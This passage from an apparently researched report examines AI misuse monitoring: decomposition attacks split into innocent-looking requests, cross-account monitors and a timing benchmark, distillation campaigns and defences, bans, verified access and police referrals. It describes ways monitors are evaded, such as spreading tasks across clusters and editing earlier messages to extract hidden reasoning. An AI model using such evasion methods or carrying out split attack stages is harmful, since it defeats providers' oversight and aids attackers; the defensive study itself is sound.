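An attacker can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Fortune (2025) reported that a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers' software gave Claude small jobs that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

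Weapons engineers in northern Yemen also split their work on missile guidance across sessions, according to Anthropic. The company's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get round European trade controls. The requests involved price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents, and each seemed routine on its own.

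Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built and tested a monitor for attacks spread over many accounts. It has to work while the attack is still going on, so it cannot regroup all earlier conversations each time a new request arrives. Instead, it does the following:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request a suspicion score.
2. The software converts the conversation so far into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which may include conversations from other accounts.
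3. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the request.

About 99% of requests experienced almost no extra delay, because they never reached the last step. The team tested the monitor on simulated attacks hidden among harmless conversations:

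| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Even the harder test had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with about 10,000 in the calculation above. Blocking 1.47% of ten million conversations would interrupt about 147,000. The recall figures also use a lenient standard, counting an attack as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests.

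Six testers who could see the monitor's scores then attacked it for two months. They found ways to spread related tasks over several clusters, so the final version checks a group of neighbouring clusters instead of one. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to try many variants, and the variants resemble each other even when they come from different accounts.

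Comparing requests for similarity may not catch an attacker who disguises each piece well. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a provider that cannot link accounts cannot reliably stop attackers who can keep trying without also interfering with honest users. In its simulations, an attacker who adapted using only whether each request had gone through eventually succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted. The provider needs other information, such as reliable links between accounts or proof of what a user has permission to do.

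### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

Detecting a split task after the agent has finished it may be too late, since nobody can recall stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, October 2026) therefore tests whether and when a monitor raises the alarm. The benchmark contains about 6,200 traces, which are records of an agent's messages and tool calls. Some contain a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests, some contain a prompt injection, and others are harmless versions for comparison.

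Each harmful trace has a harm window,

W = [E, O]

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful and O is the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag comes anywhere from message 25 to message 68. If t is the position of the first flag, the aim is to

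maximise P(E ≤ t ≤ O, given a harmful trace)

while keeping P(any flag, given a harmless trace) ≤ 0.1

The team tested 17 monitor configurations. They also reported AUC, which ignores timing. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trace a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for four configurations that used the same language model, Gemma 4:

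| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split requests | AUC, injection | First flag in window, split requests | First flag in window, injection |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Whole conversation | What the tasks add up to | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | – |
| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
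| Extracts from the conversation | The evidence in the extracts | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

The second monitor's false-positive rate on injections could not be reduced below 63%, so it has no timing result. The benchmark's design probably explains much of this failure. In the harmless injection traces, the agent reads the same hostile text as in the harmful ones but ignores it. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation would therefore flag both, and distinguishing them requires checking whether the agent obeyed the text.

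On split requests, even the best monitor put its first flag in the window only half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often when the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no harm by itself. Many providers would prefer an early warning to a late one, and accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the results of the five monitors checked by 14 to 27 percentage points. But the published figures used thresholds chosen on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing results on split requests by about 12 points on average.

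Monitors on most models also flagged 28% to 48% of the traces in which the agent refused a harmful request straight away. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors, which makes sense for a monitor that interrupts an agent. A provider looking for abusive accounts might want to keep them, because somebody who makes 50 harmful requests is worth investigating even if the model refuses them all.

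The benchmark allows monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless traces. Across 10 million conversations, that would produce about a million false alarms, so these monitors could only be an early stage of screening. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and no attacker adjusted the tasks to evade the monitors, so real attacks could be considerably harder to detect.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

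Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would still get a meaningful score even if there was no known victim. The score therefore indicates how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

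Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. More users asked for help with working inside networks they had already entered, and fewer asked for help with preparations such as writing malware. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

A change in detection could, in principle, explain the whole shift. In the first half there was about one higher-risk account for every two lower-risk ones, and in the second half there were nearly 1.3 for every one. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, but Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones, that would produce the same figures. Nothing suggests that detection changed that much, but the data cannot rule it out. The team also included only accounts with enough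 detail to classify, which might also have changed the mix.

Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was no better, with a correlation of 0.27. One plausible reason is that the model supplies skills the user lacks. Another is that the study included only accounts that had been caught, so highly skilled attackers who hid their work well would be missing from the data. Including them might make skill look more important.

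The strongest sign of high risk was lateral movement, using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The link is partly circular because the scoring weights such activity heavily.

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques would rank this group too low. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect long sequences of actions that an agent carries out by itself, which the MITRE catalogue does not yet cover.

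### Threat reports and the abuse that nobody found

Most public information about real misuse comes from reports like Anthropic's, and each company reports what it can see. A model provider can see someone preparing an operation. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a single consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system for collecting data from the country's mobile operators. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that social media companies can detect an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

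OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a scam run from Cambodia that resembles the dating apps. A network of accounts posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. People wrote some of the prompts, and an automated chatbot handled the rest. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) adds that other accounts in OpenAI's report impersonated lawyers and US law enforcement to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud.

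In July, Microsoft reported on a method it calls CaptiveCrunch, which is used to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using the same method on hotel guests' Wi-Fi connections. Anthropic could also see that the group's AI agents were rebuilding the group's malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic describes Google's 2026 threat tracker as dealing with distillation.

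These differences make it meaningless to compare the number of cases in each report. A company that reports more cases might have more abuse, detect it better or be more willing to publish. Some operations also appear in several companies' data, and none of those companies can see the whole operation. For example, the dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to suggest replies for its workers and to make profile pictures, so Anthropic shared its findings with those companies.

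All these reports describe only abuse that somebody caught, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of abuse happen, but weak evidence of how common each kind is. For instance, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, or some people may have got past them without being detected.

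Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is an impractical way for a provider to find abuse its classifiers missed, because that abuse is rare. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 100 abusive conversations and left about 9.9 million others unflagged, so reviewers would have to read about 99,000 conversations, on average, to find one of the 100.

Planting test cases is an easier way to measure recall. Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Such tests measure recall only for the kinds of abuse the testers think of, the limitation Clio was meant to overcome.

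Tips from outsiders can reveal other gaps. Anthropic found one account only after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The account was producing batches of 50 political tweets written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. If providers published how many of their cases began with a tip and how many with their own monitoring, outsiders would have at least a rough idea of how much the monitoring misses.

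## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers

A company that collects a model's answers to train a rival model may never ask for anything prohibited. It asks for code, data analysis or step-by-step reasoning that an ordinary customer might find just as useful. Providers have to detect these campaigns from patterns across many accounts, as they do with other scattered abuse.

### How answers become training data

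A rival can copy a model's programming skill without having its weight files. The rival sends the model, called the teacher, thousands of programming tasks and saves each task with its answer. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, on these pairs, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher did. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

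Distillation is an ordinary training method that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to the US think tank CNAS (2026), Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Providers object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

Researchers call the unauthorised copying of a model "model extraction". *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) traces research on it to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on training substitute models by repeatedly querying a prediction service. Researchers later extracted services built on the language model BERT in 2020 and parts of commercial language models in 2024.

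The student model does not automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers run on the provider's servers, so copying the model's answers does not copy them. The student could learn to refuse from refusals among the answers, but a rival collecting programming answers will get few refusals and can delete them. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject.

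However, a rival that distills a model can still add its own safeguards. FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers nearly always got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, but this may be due more to how much effort DeepSeek put into safety than to the source of its training data.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

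In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report gave a much higher figure for a longer period that partly overlapped with this one, and it named six other companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
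|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | – | no count | – |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily traffic was more than three times as high.

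According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. These requests are especially hard to recognise as distillation because real customers wrote them. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so watching SenseTime's own accounts would not have revealed this.

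Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distillation in February. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

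In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the companies' accusations and called distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. At least one detail looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. His point about distillation is true, but it does not answer the allegation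 about fraudulent accounts.

### Why one prompt looks harmless

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it had seen many times. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". An analyst at the recruitment firm could write the same prompt to find out why candidates abandon their applications.

Repetition revealed the campaign. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Other signs include logins from known resellers' networks, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business.

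Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For instance, an insurer that uses a model to process claims will send the same template thousands of times. Investigators therefore need several signs that point to the same group of accounts.

### Testing traffic in batches

Liu and colleagues' detector checks whether a batch of 1,500 requests, taken together, differs from ordinary traffic. It converts each request into an embedding and calculates

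difference = S(batch, batch) + S(ordinary, ordinary) − 2 × S(batch, ordinary)

where S is the average similarity between requests from the two groups in brackets. If both groups contain the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. To set the alarm threshold, the operator compares batches of ordinary traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

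| Share of the batch from an attacker | Batches flagged |
|---:|---:|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-positive rate could be much higher in practice. Each test took its harmless requests from a fairly uniform source, such as film reviews or news articles. A large provider's customers do very different kinds of work, so a batch of only the recruitment firm's CVs would differ from the provider's overall traffic. A flag on a mixed batch also doesn't identify the accounts responsible.

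Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the time at which each request arrives and the time at which its answer finishes. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request through another account. At most eight accounts are then busy at once, and the number stays remarkably steady. Khilar measures this with

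R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the individual accounts' variances

If each account is busy a fifth of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the 40 users were independent, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of about 6.4, so R would be close to 1. With the eight programs, the number hardly varies, so R is close to 0.

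Khilar's method works best once a classifier has identified some of the accounts. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it ranked the rest well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several ways of dividing requests among accounts. It could be a useful addition because an earlier content-based test identified only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts. Without any known accounts to start from, the method failed to find the campaigns that Khilar had inserted into real traffic.

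A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what their owner does with the answers.

### Blocking requests and hiding the reasoning

Anthropic tries to attribute a network of reseller accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one by one. It also requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

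Both companies also limit what a rival can collect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially valuable for training because it contains the steps as well as the result, so providers now often show customers only a summary. In an Anthropic experiment reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

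Summaries therefore reduce but do not eliminate what a rival gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also found that student models learned a meaningful amount from commercial models' summaries, even when the examples were not selected for usefulness.

Another measure restricts edits to earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers commonly make to get at the hidden reasoning. For API accounts created after 31 August 2026, Anthropic's newer models do not allow changes to the system prompt, tools or messages that came before the reasoning. OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed an edited message, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

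Specialised classifiers block requests that try to extract the reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%.

The companies report large improvements. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is in reasoning tokens, so the number of ordinary answers they collect may have fallen less. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to recognise.

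Some attackers move to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on Claude Fable and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers have had to update their software to work with the editing restrictions. O'Shei also argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. If the recruitment firm's agent misread an instruction, the full reasoning might reveal the mistake before the agent emailed any candidates, but a summary could leave the mistake out.

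### Answers that are harder to learn from

A provider can also change the model's answers. Antidistillation sampling adjusts the model's word choices so that a student model trained on its answers learns less, while trying to keep the answers useful to customers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that settings strong enough to hurt the student typically also made the original model significantly worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method's apparent success depends on assumptions about the attacker, including how many queries they can make and how much other data they have.

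*DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences that alter or restrict answers, and none combined strong protection with little harm to users. Deliberately corrupting answers reduced their quality for customers faster than it reduced their value for training. This is hard to avoid because customers and distillers both want correct, well-explained answers.

A provider could alter only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, as the three US agencies recommend. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a version that changes the style of these answers. It hindered direct copying, but a capable rewriting model could undo much of the effect. The study did not measure the harm to honest users who are wrongly suspected. That harm could be serious because, unlike a customer whose request is blocked, one who receives subtly worse code may not notice and may go on to use it.

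### Proving that a model was copied

A watermark could help a provider prove copying after the fact. If a teacher's answers slightly favour certain words in certain contexts, a student trained on enough of them might learn the same preference. The provider could then run its watermark detector on text from the suspected copy. *DistillGuard* identifies watermarking as one possible way to avoid the conflict between protecting answers and keeping them useful, because it changes the overall distribution of answers instead of making individual ones worse.

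A watermark can have very little effect on honest users, as Google's test of SynthID on Gemini answers showed. But a watermark that people don't notice may also be hard for a student model to learn. The tokens SynthID favors depend on the previous four tokens, and most four-token sequences appear too rarely in the training data for the student to learn a consistent pattern. A simpler watermark that depends on only one previous token would probably be easier to learn, but it would distort the text more.

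A positive result would not by itself prove that a developer used fraudulent accounts, because the developer could have collected watermarked answers from public websites. The provider would need to show that the mark was stronger than public text could explain. A developer could also weaken the mark by rewriting the answers before training.

### How much the rivals gained

Most of the public evidence so far comes from the providers' own records. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies corroborated some of its findings. Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and shared resellers make it harder to count each company's requests. For example, some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

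Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has cited distillation to argue for chip export controls. But its commercial interests are mixed, because distillers pay for their requests. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

It is reasonable to believe that large-scale collection took place, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much it helped. In an experiment that Khilar describes, four simulated campaigns each collected 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. Training a small model on them raised its score on a mathematics test by 2.2 to 10.4 percentage points, depending on the questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, adds that the result depends on the computing power available for training. Some exchanges may not have supplied new answers. Anthropic counted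 3 million exchanges by Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

A convincing estimate would require training the same model with and without the collected answers. Only the accused companies have the data and models to make that comparison directly.

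## What providers do after detecting abuse, and what it costs users

Once monitoring flags an account, whether for distillation, fraud or talk of violence, the provider has to decide what to do about the person using it. A mistake can cut an innocent customer off from a tool they rely on, or let a dangerous person continue.

### From a flag to a ban

The mildest response is a refusal, after which the user can simply ask something else. Anthropic can also send a warning, suspend the account or ask its owner to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the route for conversations that suggest violence:

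1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, passes the case on for closer review or finds a violation.
4. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
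5. If the case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess it in more depth. OpenAI notifies the police when the risk to other people seems imminent and credible.

Banned users can appeal. Anthropic also lets people banned from its consumer plans log in to export their data.

A ban applies only to one company's service, so companies sometimes warn each other, as OpenAI did about the account producing Kenyan political tweets. Anthropic also shares findings it considers relevant with governments and threat intelligence partners. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so a wrongly accused user who wins an appeal at one company may still be under suspicion at another, and may never learn why.

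### How many bans, and how many mistakes

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives counts for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition from Anthropic covers the previous six months:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

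Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold. Some of the increase could come from throwaway accounts created in bulk, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or signed up from an unsupported country, so it doesn't measure how much abuse there was.

They don't show how many bans were wrong either. The overturned bans equal only 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but many people probably don't appeal. The tripled success rate of appeals is a bad sign unless Anthropic just started granting them more readily. A provider could get a much better estimate by having new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans.

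OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans or appeals. It reports 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 146 for the content of conversations. OpenAI received 309 requests in the previous half-year and disclosed data in response to 209.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse reports, in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. The gap may reflect differences in the number of users and uploaded images more than in the quality of detection. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against hashes of known images, and about 2,000 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Google has traditionally published child-safety figures for its services as a whole, which makes it hard to work out Gemini's share.

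### Checking the user instead of the question

Verified-user programmes deal with dual-use requests by checking who is asking and then relaxing the safeguards for that person.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of such a programme in February. By May, the company was also rolling out a specialised model in limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Individual applicants must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they have also needed a passkey stored in hardware, so a stolen password is not enough to take over the account. Members without such a passkey return to the standard level of access.

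Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

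The recruitment firm's IT manager, who wanted to know whether one candidate could open another's files, would probably need only the first tier. The manager would submit a photo ID, the firm's registration details and a description of the work, and confirm that the firm uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least weekly. Even after approval, classifiers may block some permitted work. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things.

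The higher tiers favour established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. An independent tester cannot get Red Team access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It reviews every Specialized application with the US government, which gives the government some influence over who can use these models to test infrastructure in other countries.

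Identity checks can't predict what someone will do next. An approved employee could turn dishonest, or an intruder could take over the account. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it retain their data by default, so it can keep looking for misuse.

### Thirty days of conversations

Safety and privacy conflict most directly over data retention. Monitoring across accounts depends on stored conversations, but banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores nothing.

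Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer retention.

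Many regulated businesses found even this difficult. Both companies have since announced systems that monitor stored conversations automatically while leaving the customer in control of the data:

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What happens to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for these models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers can read the content |
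| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff review it |
| OpenAI's standard API terms | With OpenAI for up to 30 days | OpenAI can use the logs to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | OpenAI learns the type and severity; the customer gets the full alert |

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised a phased rollout from the autumn, with zero retention for eligible customers until then. The system helps when an employee or a thief with stolen credentials is misusing the account, but much less when the managers who receive the flag are responsible for the misuse. Customers also have to find people to review the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude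 logs stay in your cloud*.

Under the system previewed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI can act on an alert, but its staff cannot check whether the alert is mistaken unless the customer shares the conversation. In both systems, the provider's software still has to read the text, so customers are protected from curious employees but have to trust the software.

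Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Its API terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff could then read that customer's flagged conversations.

Ordinary users get few of these options. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers. Unlike a bank, someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a violent thought cannot negotiate over who reads the logs. Fear that someone will read the conversation might discourage that person from asking for help, which is probably the best argument against routine human review.

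### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior management to contact Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan.

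On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI learned that she had opened a second account only after the police named her. Its system for catching returning users had missed the account.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had relaxed its referral criteria some months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

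OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reports. In September the province sued, alleging that the review team had recommended a referral and that the company's leaders had refused. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

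On 3 December, a US judge ordered most of the chat logs released on 8 December, but withheld conversations about weapons and explosives for now. OpenAI had cited privacy law, but the judge found that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy regulator to hand over documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. The logs should help outsiders judge how clear the warning was, although they can't establish whether the police would have prevented the attack.

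### When a provider should call the police

The old criteria seem too strict, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when and where it will happen. Looser criteria will catch more of these people, but also many more harmless people.

In a hypothetical case, 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The provider's reviewers identify 80 of the 100, but also wrongly flag one in every 100,000 other users. If the provider reports everyone they flag, the police would receive 80 justified reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Some of the mistaken reports would be about novelists, or people in a mental health crisis for whom a police visit could be dangerous.

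A reasonable policy would be to refer a case when trained reviewers find specific signs that the threat is real, such as access to a weapon or an interest in a particular school, even if the user mentions no date. The provider should send only the relevant parts of the conversation. A ban alone is a poor response to someone who may be violent offline, because it does nothing about the danger and can leave the provider unable to see what the person does next.

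정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean lawyer's column on the case, points out that a company risks a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a breach of privacy claim if it does. A provider that monitors for danger may also face more liability than one that doesn't. If courts extended that liability too far, companies would have a reason to monitor less.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The number of referrals will mean little unless OpenAI also reports how many proved justified. Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive.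 Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for such reports.

### What the law requires

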